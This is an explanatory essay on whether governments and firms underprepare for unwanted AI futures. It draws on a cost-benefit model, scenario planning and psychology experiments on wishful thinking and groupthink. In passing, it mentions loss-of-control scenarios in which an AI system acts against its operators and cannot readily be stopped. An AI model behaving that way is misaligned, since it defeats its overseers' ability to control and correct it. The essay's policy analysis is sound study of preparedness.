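# Do Institutions Underprepare for AI Scenarios They Do Not Want?

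## What does it mean to underprepare for an unwanted scenario?

Preparedness is the money, plans, legal powers, staff and exercises that an institution puts in place before an event to reduce its harm. Governments and companies are far better prepared for some dangers than for others, and one explanation is that leaders give too little thought and money to futures they dislike because they dislike them. People now make this charge about artificial intelligence. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of debates over AI risk, lists six speakers who blame complacency and denial for delays in safety work. Part of their argument is that researchers and institutions look away because the risks are unsettling. The analysis also lists a charge against some people who warn about AI, that they feel it threatens their status and so campaign to suppress it and slant their warnings accordingly.

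A case from New Zealand shows how hard it is to check a charge of self-deception. After the Ebola outbreak that began in 2013, two companies, one in energy and one in retail, paid for a study of what a pandemic would do to the country's supply chains. The study team interviewed senior officials and supply-chain experts, and in 2015 it published detailed recommendations to find out which suppliers and transport links were at risk, make some low-cost changes, and watch for early signs. Neither the government nor business did anything noticeable. When a new virus appeared in China five years later, the team urged the firms to reread the report, but it was too late to help. Day and Dennis, a marketing scholar and a consultant who worked on the warning, blame self-deception, myopia and inertia in an essay about the case. But they also mention that New Zealand's leaders had never lived through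 a pandemic, that Ebola seemed remote, that nobody had much incentive to act, and that the report was dense. Any of these might have been enough to explain the inaction without self-deception.

A scenario is a description of one way the future could go, used for planning and not as a forecast. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five. They range from "Slow Burn", where progress slows and disruption stays small, to "Take-Off", where AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and systems that do not act as intended pose severe risks. *AI Scenarios 2030* also distinguishes possible, plausible, probable and preferred futures. In these terms, the charge of underpreparing is that leaders let their preferences influence which futures they consider probable or plan for.

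An undesirable scenario is a future that an institution, or in practice the people who run it, would prefer not to happen. Which scenarios are undesirable therefore depends on the institution. Day and Dennis report that in 2017, planners at Shell built four scenarios around two uncertainties, the world's demand for energy and the spread of alternatives to fossil fuels. In the worst scenario for Shell, demand for crude oil peaked around the mid-2020s, an outcome a climate ministry would have welcomed.

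Dread, a strong fear of an outcome, can lower attention and spending when people avoid thinking about it, or raise them when people can think of nothing else. So an unwanted future can still get too much money. Desirability bias, or wishful thinking, is the narrower tendency to judge an outcome more likely because one wants it, or less likely because one does not. Psychologists have tested for it in laboratory experiments.

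### How much preparation is enough?

"Underprepare" needs a benchmark, and a simple one comes from cost-benefit reasoning. Suppose an institution faces scenario *s*, which has probability *p*. If *s* happens after the institution has spent *x* on preparing, the loss is L(*x*), which shrinks as *x* grows, with diminishing returns. The total expected cost is then

*x* + *p* · L(*x*)

and it is lowest where the last unit of spending averts exactly one unit of expected loss, so that *p* times the fall in L equals 1:

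−*p* · L′(*x*) = 1

Here L′(*x*) is the rate at which the loss changes as spending rises. Another dollar of spending reduces the loss by more than a dollar before that point and by less than a dollar after it.

Disliking a scenario more never justifies preparing for it less, because dislike should affect the choice of *x* only through the loss L. If ministers find *s* horrible for reasons that spending can't change, their horror adds a constant to L and leaves the best *x* the same. If they are horrified by harm that preparation can reduce, each dollar lowers L by more, and the best *x* goes up.

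If L(*x*) = 100e^(−*x*), in billions of dollars, and *p* = 10%, an unprepared institution has an expected loss of $10 billion. The condition above becomes 10e^(−*x*) = 1, so the best spending is ln 10, or about $2.3 billion, which leaves an expected loss of $1 billion and a total expected cost of $3.3 billion. An institution that acts as if *p* were 2% spends only ln 2, or about $0.7 billion, and believes its total expected cost is $1.7 billion. Its true expected loss is $5 billion, and its true total is $5.7 billion. It saves $1.6 billion on preparation but takes on an extra $4 billion of expected loss.

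An institution can be unprepared for *s* without being underprepared. On the same curve, if *p* is below 1%, even the first dollar of preparation averts less than a dollar of expected loss, so the right budget is zero. The benchmark also leaves out prevention, meaning spending that makes *s* less likely. If prevention cuts *p* from 10% to 5%, the best preparation budget drops from $2.3 billion to $1.6 billion. Thin contingency plans may therefore be sensible for an institution with a large prevention programme.

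An auditor who saw only that officials spent 0.7 billion could not tell why. The officials may believe that *p* is 2%, in which case they spent the right amount for a probability that is too low. Or they may correctly accept that *p* is 10% and still stop at 0.7 billion, where the next dollar would avert five dollars of expected loss. Either error could skew preparation against unwanted futures, and telling them apart requires knowing what probability the officials actually believed.

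Research on natural hazards has examples of both. In *The Ostrich Paradox*, Meyer and Kunreuther describe householders who underestimate the chance of a flood and so find insurance overpriced, and householders who plan over short horizons and balk at the upfront cost of protection that would pay for itself. They suggest a different remedy for each problem. For people who misjudge the odds, they suggest presenting the risk over a longer period, so that a one-in-100 yearly chance of a severe hurricane becomes "greater than 1-in-4" over 25 years (the correct figure is about 22%). For people put off by the upfront bill, they suggest a long-term loan that spreads it.

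### Rival explanations

Meyer and Kunreuther trace poor preparation to six biases: myopia, amnesia, optimism, inertia, simplification and herding. Only optimism, the tendency to underestimate the likelihood of harm, is close to the idea that disliking a scenario leads to poor preparation. The other five would apply equally to an event nobody had feelings about.

Short time horizons are enough to reproduce the result of the worked example. If *s* has a 10% chance of happening, spread evenly over ten years, and a minister expects to serve for two, the chance that *s* happens during the minister's term is about 2%. A minister who cares only about that term will spend 0.7 billion, even without wishful thinking.

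| Rival explanation | How it cuts spending | What would tell it apart from dislike |
|---|---|---|
| Short time horizons | Leaders discount harm that falls after they have left | They neglect distant good futures as much as distant bad ones |
| Attention to recent events | Leaders fund defences against the last disaster and forget older ones | Spending jumps after an event and then decays, though the event is as unwelcome as ever |
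| Low tractability | Leaders think nothing they can buy would reduce the loss much | Outside engineers agree with them, and spending rises once an effective measure appears |
| Cost | Leaders need the money elsewhere, or cannot find it all at once | Spending rises when a lender spreads the bill, and leaders also refuse equally dear measures against events they feel neutral about |
| Lack of political credit | Nobody thanks leaders for a disaster that did no harm | Leaders' private estimates match those of outside experts, and officials who do not face voters spend more |
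| Fear of what planning would signal | Leaders expect a plan to alarm the public or encourage an opponent | Leaders plan in secret, which people who wished the scenario away would not bother to do |

The clearest evidence that dislike causes underpreparation would come from two institutions that face the same scenario with the same information, where one wants it and the other does not. If the one that does not want it gives it lower odds, or spends less on preparing than its own odds and losses justify, that would be hard to explain with the other explanations in the table. A single institution whose preference reversed while the evidence stayed the same would be nearly as informative. Finding that institutions spend more than the benchmark on unwanted scenarios would be evidence against the claim that they underprepare for them.

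Real cases are rarely that tidy. After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan disrupted its supply chains, Toyota made suppliers hold enough chips for up to six months of production. In the first half of 2021, according to Day and Dennis, it ran at 92% of capacity while Ford and GM ran at 60%. Ford presumably didn't want a chip shortage any more than Toyota did, but Toyota had a recent and painful memory of disruption. This favours the second row of the table, though a single comparison between carmakers is weak evidence.

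Some rival explanations for underpreparation lie in planning rules. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years off or have an assessed likelihood below one in 100,000 years. Officials who follow that rule will neglect a slow-building novel danger whether or not they dread it.

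Low tractability can make low spending correct. Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 government capabilities against a library of AI crises. Some scenarios of loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it, needed as many as 12 of the 13 at once, with no substitutes. If one gap voids the whole response, L stays flat until nearly everything is in place. The rule about the last dollar, which assumes a smooth curve, then fails, and a government that can afford only half the list may be right to buy none of it. The study was a pilot that covered 13 of 65 capabilities, with no more than two ratings for each, so the shape of the curve is a guess. Dislike of a scenario can bias that guess, since it is comforting to believe that nothing can be done about a future one would rather not discuss, so estimates of tractability need to come from people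 with no stake in the answer.

### The objection to planning by scenario

The benchmark assumes that someone has estimated *p*, but scenario planning usually does without an estimate. *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on automating scenario planning, describes it as a way to prepare for the future without trying to forecast it, in which analysts write a small set of credible futures and the organisation prepares to respond to each. The Government Office for Science excludes estimates of likelihood from the scope of its AI scenarios.

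In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution paper, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) think that planning without probabilities is dangerous if done carelessly, because planners ask how bad an outcome would be and stop asking how likely it is. They grant that the approach has uses, since officials tend to round small probabilities down to zero and invented scenarios can expose real gaps. For example, Dark Winter, a 2001 smallpox exercise, showed that hospitals had no spare capacity for a surge of patients.

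Montgomery and Nelson worry that frightening stories cause "probability neglect", in which people treat being vulnerable to something as if it were likely. Detail makes this worse, because listeners find a fuller story more believable even though each added condition can only make it less probable. A few exotic scenarios then crowd out a larger number of ordinary ones. They cite Nancy Kanwisher's finding that 90% of the nuclear war scenarios written at the RAND Corporation in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, which was highly unlikely. Planning around surprise encouraged hair-trigger alert, which raised the chance of an accidental launch. They also cite the "one percent doctrine" applied to Iraq's supposed weapons, under which officials had to treat a 1% chance of a threat as a certainty. On the curve above, an institution that did so would spend 4.6 billion on a scenario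 whose expected loss without preparation was 1 billion.

Mengesha and colleagues, who favour scenario planning, report a similar distortion. Of the 15 national planning scenarios used by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, 12 concerned terrorism, and the list of capabilities drawn from them also emphasised terrorism. Here, fear of an outcome led to too much preparation for it, the opposite of the claim that institutions underprepare for outcomes they dislike.

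Experimental evidence supports the objection, at least as it concerns the probabilities people assign. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's book, describes an exercise in which experts judged whether Canada would break up. Their probabilities summed to 1.0 when the question was simple, but to 1.58 on average when Tetlock split it into detailed sub-scenarios. The sum reached 2.09 among the "foxes", the flexible thinkers who otherwise forecast best. Even after their figures were adjusted to add up to one, the foxes did no better than their more dogmatic colleagues.

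The damage seems to be avoidable. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned people to about 45 minutes of training in scenarios, the same amount in probability, or none. The scenario training taught people to imagine more futures and warned them against letting the probabilities add up to more than one. People who took it forecast better than those with no training, and people trained in probability did better still. The questions stayed open for about three months on average, so the result concerns short-range accuracy and doesn't show whether anyone prepares better. *Polyscene* calls the evidence mixed on the broader question of whether scenario planning counters bias.

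*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), answers the objection with an example from defence planning. Defence planners disagree about how likely a war over Taiwan is, but they work out responses anyway, choosing contingencies that are plausible, consequential and demanding. The report warns against anchoring plans on "comfortable, seemingly probable futures", which is close to the charge that institutions underprepare for scenarios they dislike. It also sets out a common argument that underpreparing is worse than overpreparing, but concedes that this argument, pushed far enough, can justify almost any level of precaution.

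The arithmetic supports the concession. With L(*x*) = 100e^(−*x*) and a true *p* of 10%, acting as if *p* were 2% adds 2.4 billion to the total cost, while acting as if it were 50% adds only 0.8 billion. But with L(*x*) = 100/(1 + *x*), where extra spending keeps reducing losses but more slowly, both mistakes add the same 2.2 billion. The asymmetry therefore depends on how well preparation works, and anyone who claims it has to argue for it case by case.

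Disagreement among experts need not prevent planners from setting a budget. Expected cost is linear in *p*, so if two equally credible experts say 1% and 19%, the best budget is the one for 10%. An official who adopted the lower figure because the experts disagreed would, on the first curve, spend nothing. Planners who think the experts are too far apart for an average to be meaningful can instead follow Mengesha and colleagues and buy capabilities that help in many scenarios, without assigning weights to them. Mengesha and colleagues admit that choosing which scenarios to include is itself a way of weighting them. Judgments about probability therefore still affect the plan, but they are harder to see and easier for preference to influence.

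*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) proposed combining scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting, and *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021) restated the case. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, 2026) turns the idea into a procedure. Planners write scenarios as usual, break each one into drivers and observable signals, and turn the signals into questions with definite answers. Forecasters assign probabilities to the questions, and planners feed these back into the scenarios, which they revise when an answer surprises everyone. A government could do the same with the five AI scenarios from the Government Office for Science. Until it does, a department can use them for rehearsal but cannot derive a budget from them.

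## Does wanting an outcome change how people prepare for it?

Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. These figures don't prove wishful thinking, as Krizan and Windschitl (2007) explain in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, a review of the experiments on desirability bias. What voters had heard about a candidate could have shaped both their votes and their forecasts. Some voters may also have come to like a candidate because they expected him to win.

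Excessive optimism doesn't prove that wanting an outcome makes people expect it. People may underestimate their risk of a disease because nobody has told them what makes a person vulnerable to it. Roulette players may expect their number to come up because they misunderstand chance.

To show that desire is the cause, researchers have to change how much people want an outcome and hold everything else constant. Krizan and Windschitl therefore included only experiments that deliberately varied how desirable an outcome was and then asked participants to predict it, judge its likelihood or bet on it. They also required that participants had no real control over the outcome, because people with control can act on their desires, which gives them a good reason to expect what they want. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder, and a minister who dreads floods may build a dam. Seventeen research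 reports met these conditions, and most of their experiments used games of chance.

| What participants gave | Kind of event | People | Pooled effect of wanting the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prediction of what would happen | Games of chance | 841 | Odds of predicting it were 2.26 times as high |
| A judgment of how likely it was | Games of chance | 286 | 0.01 standard deviations, effectively nothing |
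| A judgment of how likely it was | Contests between people or firms | 409 | 0.20 standard deviations, a small effect |

An odds ratio of 2.26 is large. If people predict an outcome half the time when they don't want it, the ratio implies that they predict it about 69% of the time when they do. But when similar people were asked for the probability of similar card draws, they gave almost identical answers whether or not they wanted the card.

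The studies behind the small effect in the bottom row disagree a lot. In two darts experiments, participants rated their own team's chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than the opposing team did, although the experimenter had only just assigned the teams. In a trivia contest where participants earned more if their teammate won, they were too optimistic about the teammate's chances in easy categories such as fast food chains and too pessimistic in hard ones such as baroque music, so there was no overall bias. In another study, offering people a lottery ticket that depended on whether the Dow Jones index moved by 20 points in a week did not affect the probabilities they gave, though a prize for accuracy may have suppressed any bias.

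Bets are harder to interpret. Three of the four betting studies found that people staked more on outcomes they wanted, but two of the reports left out figures that Krizan and Windschitl needed to pool the results. If someone bets on a card that will cost them money and it comes up, they win the bet but lose money on the card. People may avoid such bets because they seem dull, confusing or unlucky, without misjudging the odds.

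That explanation matters here because spending on preparedness is also a bet that benefits people only if a disaster happens. If people dislike betting against themselves, they could accept the correct probability of a disaster and still spend too little preparing for it.

### Guesses and probabilities

Most of the strong evidence in the table's top row comes from a single task, which the psychologist Marks devised in 1951. The experimenter tells participants what share of the cards in a deck are marked and whether drawing a marked card will win or lose them something. Participants then predict whether the card they draw will be marked. Marks tested children. When only 10% of the cards were marked, nearly half of the children expected to draw one if it would gain them a point, and none did if it would lose them a point. The gap was smaller among adults in a 1953 version, who predicted a marked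 card 61% of the time when it meant a gain and 48% of the time when it meant a loss.

Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, counted twelve studies that used this task or a close variant with such predictions, and all twelve found a bias. They suspected that the bias was weak evidence about what people believed. Someone facing a deck with five marked and five unmarked cards has no reason to expect one kind over the other, so any prediction is a guess. On this account, which they call biased guessing, people know that the chance is 50% but may guess the outcome they would like.

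Windschitl and colleagues ran five experiments that changed the task piece by piece to test other possible explanations for the bias. Experimenters who knew which card paid might have hinted at it by their tone. Desire might make "4 out of 10" seem larger than it is. Or people might need less evidence before predicting something they want. In the first experiment, 15 students made predictions about 30 decks of ten cards after a computer told them which cards would win or lose them a dollar. The bias persisted even though the experimenter who drew the cards couldn't see the screen and students earned 25 cents for each correct prediction. Later experiments replaced card draws with nonrandom events or asked for likelihoods instead of predictions. Together, the five experiments supported biased guessing.

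Later studies found similar results. Park, Windschitl and colleagues found more bias in predictions than in likelihood judgments. In *The desirability bias in predictions under aleatory and epistemic uncertainty*, Windschitl, Miller and colleagues found that the bias was larger when the evidence for the possible outcomes was about equally strong. Whether the event was truly random made no consistent difference. In *Investigation of motivated forecasting in binary event sequences*, Park (2024) tested predictions about the next event after a streak. When people knew that the odds were even, or when the events were athletic performances, the bias stayed about the same size regardless of the streak's length.

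If biased guessing is right, the answer an official gives depends heavily on how the question is asked. The benchmark for how much to spend needs a probability, which people seem able to give without much distortion. But an official asked only "will this happen in the next five years?" has to guess, and will lean towards the answer they would like. Plans based on a single expected future are more exposed to this bias than plans based on stated probabilities.

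### Preparing for the worst, or not

Krizan and Windschitl's review covers expectations and bets, but the claim that institutions underprepare is about how they prepare. *Behaving Optimistically* (Stuart, Windschitl and colleagues, 2017) directly tested whether the desirability of an outcome affects preparation. In five studies, the researchers varied how desirable the possible outcomes of an event were, kept the event uncertain and out of the participants' control, and measured what participants did to prepare. One study used hypothetical events, two used a computer activity that recorded behaviour trial by trial, and the last two used the ending of a videotaped basketball game.

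Participants tended to behave as if the outcome they wanted was the more likely one. There were good reasons to expect the opposite. People sometimes lower their expectations so that bad news hurts less, and some feel that acting as if all will be well tempts fate. Either habit would make people prepare more for an outcome they dread.

This is the closest laboratory evidence for the claim that institutions underprepare for outcomes they dislike. The researchers set the desirability themselves, so the preference must have caused the difference in behaviour, and the objection to the 1932 election figures doesn't apply. But participants may not have believed the bad outcome was less likely. In some of the studies, Stuart and colleagues also collected predictions and likelihood judgments, and desirability affected these measures differently. A participant who disliked getting ready for an unwelcome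 ending could have prepared for the pleasant one and still stated the odds correctly. The stakes in a videotaped ball game are also much lower than those of a reserve hospital or an emergency law.

Bracing does occur elsewhere. *On Averting Negative Emotion* describes research in which students at first overestimated their coming grades, then underestimated them as the time to find out approached. This timing limits how much bracing can improve preparedness. Students who turn pessimistic after the exam can no longer study for it. A government that turned pessimistic two days before a hurricane would still have time to evacuate a city but not to raise the levees.

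Some experiments find that people judge a bad outcome more likely because it is bad. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* describes one in which participants saw a grid of apples and estimated the chance that a farmer's daughter would pick a bad one at random. They gave a higher chance when the bad apples were fatally poisonous than when they were merely sour. The paper is mainly about the belief that misfortune is more likely to happen to other people than to oneself. Its researchers devised a test without the flaws they saw in the usual one, and they found no sign that desire biased people's estimates. In some careful experiments, then, dislike lowers the odds people give, in others it raises them, and in others it has no effect.

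### Shocks and losses

The disagreement may come from differences in what participants stood to lose. Most of the laboratory studies offered a prize, whereas Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, threatened people with electric shocks or losing money in five experiments with 1,714 participants.

In the first experiment, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory saw a striped pattern for 150 milliseconds and said whether it tilted left or right. Before each trial they learned which tilt carried a one-in-three chance of a mild but painful shock within eight seconds of the pattern. Their answer had no effect on the shock and accuracy earned a bonus, so it made sense to report what they saw. They were right 72.3% of the time when the pattern was safe and 68.6% when it could bring a shock. Engelmann and colleagues also paid them to state how confident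 they were, using a method that rewards honest probabilities, and found a bias of about the same size. This counts against the view that only guesses are biased.

Three more experiments ran online, with the loss of money as the threat. The gap in accuracy between safe and dangerous patterns was about 17 percentage points when 221 people judged a single tilted pattern, and about 4 points when 426 people combined eight patterns shown in a row. It was about 8 points when 407 people judged whether an array of 100 dots was mostly red or mostly blue. Averaged over everyone in the four experiments, accuracy was 78.1% for safe patterns and 69.8% for dangerous ones.

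The 8.3-point gap counts the bias twice, since wishful thinking makes people more accurate when the truth is pleasant and less accurate when it isn't. With equal numbers of each pattern, those averages mean people reported the dangerous one about 46% of the time instead of 50%. Engelmann and colleagues warn that the size of such effects depends heavily on context and shouldn't be carried over to other settings, but they point out that researchers who study radiologists consider a gain of a few points of accuracy in reading mammograms an achievement.

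Their theory of why this happens is simple enough to write down. Suppose the evidence supports a belief of strength *p* that the dangerous pattern appeared, and the person talks themselves down from it by an amount *d*. This brings relief during the wait, worth σ*qZ* · *d*, where *Z* is how bad the shock is, *q* is its probability if the pattern was dangerous, and σ is how much the person suffers from anticipation. It also costs something. A false belief lowers the chance of winning the accuracy prize *M*, and believing against the evidence takes mental effort, which a parameter λ measures. λ is larger when the evidence is clearer. Both costs grow with the square of *d*, so the person picks *d* to minimise

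(*M*/2 + λ) · *d*² − σ*qZ* · *d*

and the best choice is

*d* = σ*qZ* / (*M* + 2λ)

The accuracy gap in the experiments corresponds to twice this amount. The formula implies that people deceive themselves more when the threat is worse, and less when accuracy pays better or the evidence is clearer.

Only the prediction about evidence held up well. In all four experiments the bias was larger for patterns that were harder to read. In the shock experiment it was about 8 points for the hardest patterns and about 2.5 for the others. Raising the accuracy prize had no effect on the bias in the first three experiments, though people took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder. The larger prize was 20 to 200 times the smaller one, depending on the experiment. Raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made people report more anxiety but increased the bias by only 2.7 points, which could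 easily have been chance.

The dot task was different because people had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots to get a better answer. The 9% who said they always counted were right 88% of the time, against 73% for those who never did, and they showed little bias. Among people who sometimes counted, a bigger prize reduced the bias. People chose whether to count, so some of the difference may reflect the kind of person who counts dots. Still, Engelmann and colleagues revised their theory in response. In the new version, people deceive themselves freely up to a limit set by the quality of the evidence, so money helps only when it leads them to get better evidence.

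The fifth experiment compared losses with gains. Three hundred people started with £16 and lost 50 pence each time the bad pattern appeared over 32 trials. Another 300 started with nothing and gained 50 pence each time the good pattern appeared. Both groups faced the same distribution of final earnings, with an average of £8. The first group showed wishful thinking of about 14 points, while the second showed pessimism of about 5 points. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that some people in the gains group were hedging, reporting the disappointing pattern so that they would at least collect the accuracy bonus if they missed the gain. The pessimism was smaller among people who described themselves as risk-loving, as expected if people were hedging.

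This could explain why so many earlier studies found little. Engelmann and colleagues mention one unpublished result on gains that later researchers failed to replicate, another study that found the bias in one of three tasks, and a third that found no sign of it in how people updated their beliefs about winning prizes. The claim about institutions concerns losses, so the null results for gains are weaker evidence against it than they first appear.

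The design is an imperfect model of preparedness. Participants judged something they had just seen, which is more like misreading a warning than misjudging a distant future. They also could not protect themselves from the shock. A comforting belief cost them part of their accuracy bonus, but it could do far more harm to an unprepared institution.

### Does feedback cure it?

People might grow out of wishful thinking if events repeatedly proved them wrong. American football gives fans a good chance to do so, because they see clear results every week. In *Hope Over Experience*, Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) asked fans to predict the winner and winning margin of each game in the 17-week 2008 season, and paid them according to their accuracy. The analysis covers the 386 fans who answered in at least 14 weeks.

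Fans picked their favourite team to win 77% of the time in the first week, 63% in midseason and about 70% at the end. They picked other teams about half the time. Favourite teams might be better teams, so Massey and colleagues controlled for the bookmakers' point spread, the actual result, each team's record and how well the fan knew the team. A fan was still 16 percentage points more likely to predict a win for a favourite team. The bias rose in weeks when fans said they wanted the win more. It was largest when the bookmakers thought the game was close, and fans then treated a favourite team with an even chance as if it had a 70% chance of winning.

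As the season went on, the fans got better at telling the games their favourite team would win from those it would lose, but they kept predicting too many wins.

Researchers cannot randomly assign people a favourite team for life, so the study would fail Krizan and Windschitl's selection rule, although the week-to-week variation makes other explanations harder to believe. It also relies on predicted winners, the kind of answer most open to biased guessing. A fan who picks their own team in an even game may know that it is even. Biased guessing would also produce the observed bias in close games and its absence in one-sided ones.

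In the political version of the experiment, *The Heart Trumps the Head*, Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017) asked 900 people who they wanted to win the 2016 US presidential election and who they thought would win, then showed them evidence favouring one candidate or the other. People changed their forecasts more when the evidence favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not it agreed with what they already believed. *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat* links poor preparation to a similar reluctance to absorb bad news about oneself. Engelmann and colleagues note that critics think unbiased updating could produce some of the best-known results in the research on this reluctance.

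Foresight experts use the Delphi method, which is supposed to help with this kind of bias. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed it in the 1950s. A panel of experts answers a questionnaire anonymously, the organiser sends back a summary of the group's answers, often with the reasons, and the experts revise theirs. This repeats until the answers settle. Anonymity stops people from deferring to the most senior panellist, and the summary shows outliers how far their answers are from everyone else's.

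Repeated Delphi rounds should reduce desirability bias more when panel members want different outcomes. Suppose the evidence supports a 30% chance of some event. If half the panel hope it won't happen and say 20%, while the other half hope it will and say 40%, more rounds will pull people towards the correct estimate in the middle. If everyone hopes it won't happen and says 20%, more rounds will only make them more confident in that estimate. The football fans could learn from results, but a Delphi panel forecasting the world in 2040 learns only what its other members think.

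Bias in a Delphi panel is also difficult to measure. Organisers can ask experts to rate how probable and how desirable an event is, then check whether the two ratings correlate. But as with the 1932 election, a correlation wouldn't show that desire influenced the forecast. An engineer who is convinced that hydrogen lorries will succeed may have built a career on them and want them to succeed for that reason. It would be better to recruit people with opposing interests and compare the probabilities they give after seeing the same evidence.

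### From individuals to institutions

The experiments make it plausible that institutions underprepare for scenarios they do not want, since wanting an outcome can change what people do to prepare, and threats distort how people read ambiguous evidence even when accuracy is rewarded. How much this would raise expected costs depends on the scenario's actual probability. On the first cost curve in the previous section, where an unprepared institution loses $100 billion, the best budget in billions is the natural logarithm of 100*p*. An official who mistakes a 50% chance for 46% raises total expected cost by less than $4 million. The same four-point error at 5% leads the official to spend nothing and raises total expected cost by $2.4 billion.

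Most of the experiments used odds near even, where the bias tends to be largest. Disasters that governments prepare for are mostly much less likely than that. The card studies still found biased predictions at odds as low as 10%, but the participants knew the odds exactly. Nobody knows the odds of a new kind of catastrophe to within a few percentage points, and Engelmann and colleagues found the most wishful thinking when the odds were ambiguous. I would not treat this as proof that the bias extends to unlikely catastrophes, because none of these experiments tested an ambiguous 1% risk.

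Engelmann and colleagues' volunteers would feel the shock themselves, whereas an official who plans for a flood may live on high ground and have little anxiety to soothe. People also vary a good deal in how biased they are. When Engelmann and colleagues split each person's trials in half, the bias in one half correlated at around 0.5 with the bias in the other, and some participants were consistently pessimistic. An institution's leaning may therefore depend on whom it chooses to interpret the warnings.

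The experiments also deliberately gave participants no control over the outcome, whereas governments and companies can often make an unwanted future less likely. When officials who are working hard to prevent something give it low odds, their estimate may be accurate.

The results on incentives are probably the most useful for designing institutions. Larger rewards for accuracy made people try harder but didn't make them less biased, except where extra effort could get them better evidence. This suggests that an agency would gain more from paying for monitoring, tests and independent measurements than from punishing officials whose forecasts turn out wrong. But that assumes whoever sees the better evidence can act on it. In a large organisation, the analyst who reads a warning rarely sets the budget, and the warning has to pass through several people who may not want to hear it.

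## Why do organisations refuse to plan for outcomes they oppose?

Refusing to face bad news can spread from person to person, and *Groupthink*, by the economist Roland Bénabou (2013), models when it does. In the model, people working on a shared project all hear the same news about it. Each can accept the news or explain it away, and then chooses whether to continue or stop. Nobody has inside information, so this differs from the usual account of herding, in which people copy colleagues who seem to know more.

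Each person eventually receives

θ · [α · *e* + (1 − α) · *E*]

Here *e* is 1 if the person presses on and 0 if they stop, and *E* is the share of colleagues who press on. θ is the value of pressing on, given the news. α is the weight on the person's own choice, and 1 − α is the weight on everyone else's.

People also feel hope and dread while they wait. Bénabou accounts for this by adding *s* times the payoff a person expects, where *s* measures how much these feelings matter to them. Engelmann and colleagues include a similar term in their theory of the shock experiments, but in Bénabou's model other people's choices affect how much there is to dread.

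Suppose the news is bad and α is 0.5. If θ is −4, so that pressing on does damage, a realist who stops while every colleague presses on still loses 4 × 0.5 = 2. If θ is +2, the realist gains 1 from the colleagues' efforts. If the colleagues stop too, the realist neither gains nor loses in either case. Colleagues' denial therefore makes the truth harder to face, and looking away more tempting, when their mistakes do harm, but makes the truth easier to face when their mistakes help. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

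### Two habits, one set of facts

For some values, a group can settle into either habit. Suppose there was a 90% chance that the news would be good and θ would be 4, but the news is bad and θ is −4. Pressing on takes 1 unit of effort from each person, and *s* is 0.65. The table gives one member's total, including feelings but not discounting or any effort that self-deception takes.

| After bad news | Member accepts it and stops | Member denies it and presses on |
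|---|---|---|
| Colleagues accept it and stop | 0 | −0.4 |
| Colleagues deny it and press on | −3.3 | −2.9 |

In the top row, a lone denier spends 1 on effort, loses 2 when the project fails and enjoys 2.6 worth of false hope, which isn't quite enough to pay for the mistake. In the bottom row, a lone realist loses 2 through the colleagues' mistakes and suffers another 1.3 of dread. A denier in that group spends 1 and loses 4, but gets 2.1 of hope and comes out slightly ahead. (The hope is smaller here because people who habitually explain away bad news half know it, and trust their good impressions less.)

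A realistic group therefore stays realistic and a group in denial stays in denial, though the people and the news are the same. Bénabou shows that for some values of *s* both habits can sustain themselves if

(1 − *q*)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L)

where *q* is the chance of good news, and θ_H and θ_L are the values of θ after good and bad news. In the example the left side is 0.8 and the right side is 2, and both habits last for any *s* between about 0.58 and 0.75. Everyone does better in the realistic group, but nobody in the other group gains by being the first to face facts.

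Making the bad outcome worse doesn't necessarily deepen the denial. If θ is −8 after bad news, a member of a group in denial gets −6.6 by accepting the news and −7.2 by denying it, so the group's denial ends. Bénabou finds that when members' fates depend closely enough on one another, worse news can instead frighten a realistic group into denial. The model therefore gives no general reason to expect institutions to neglect the worst scenarios most.

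In a hierarchy, workers tend to adopt their manager's beliefs. Workers can lose their jobs if their manager ignores bad news, while a worker who ignores it mostly wastes some effort. Workers therefore have more to fear from a deluded manager than the manager has from deluded workers. If the difference is large enough, workers will always deny bad news when their manager does and be realistic when their manager is. Sharing the manager's denial is worse for planning than only pretending to, because workers who believe it stop looking for contrary evidence.

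Bénabou expects denial mainly in ventures with new and complex technology, where success is likely and profitable and failure is unlikely but disastrous, and in groups whose members can't easily leave. He mentions global warming as a problem nobody can escape.

### Why protect dissent in advance?

Someone who brings bad news back to a group in denial may be ignored. In the example, if *s* is above about 1.6, everyone in the group is happier in denial than they would be if they all faced the truth. Bénabou calls the dissenter's position "the curse of Cassandra". Below that level, the group would gain by changing course, but its members have to do it at the same time, and they may suspect the dissenter's motives.

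Before any news arrives, the same people would choose not to deny bad news. Denial hurts them in bad times, when they waste effort and deepen the loss, and in good times, because they can never be sure that the good news is real. With *s* at 0.65, denial lowers each member's expected total by 0.76, and when pressing on does damage, it lowers that total for every value of *s*. An organisation that knows this will want to commit early to protection for whistle-blowers, a free press or official devil's advocates, so that it can't later silence people who bring bad news.

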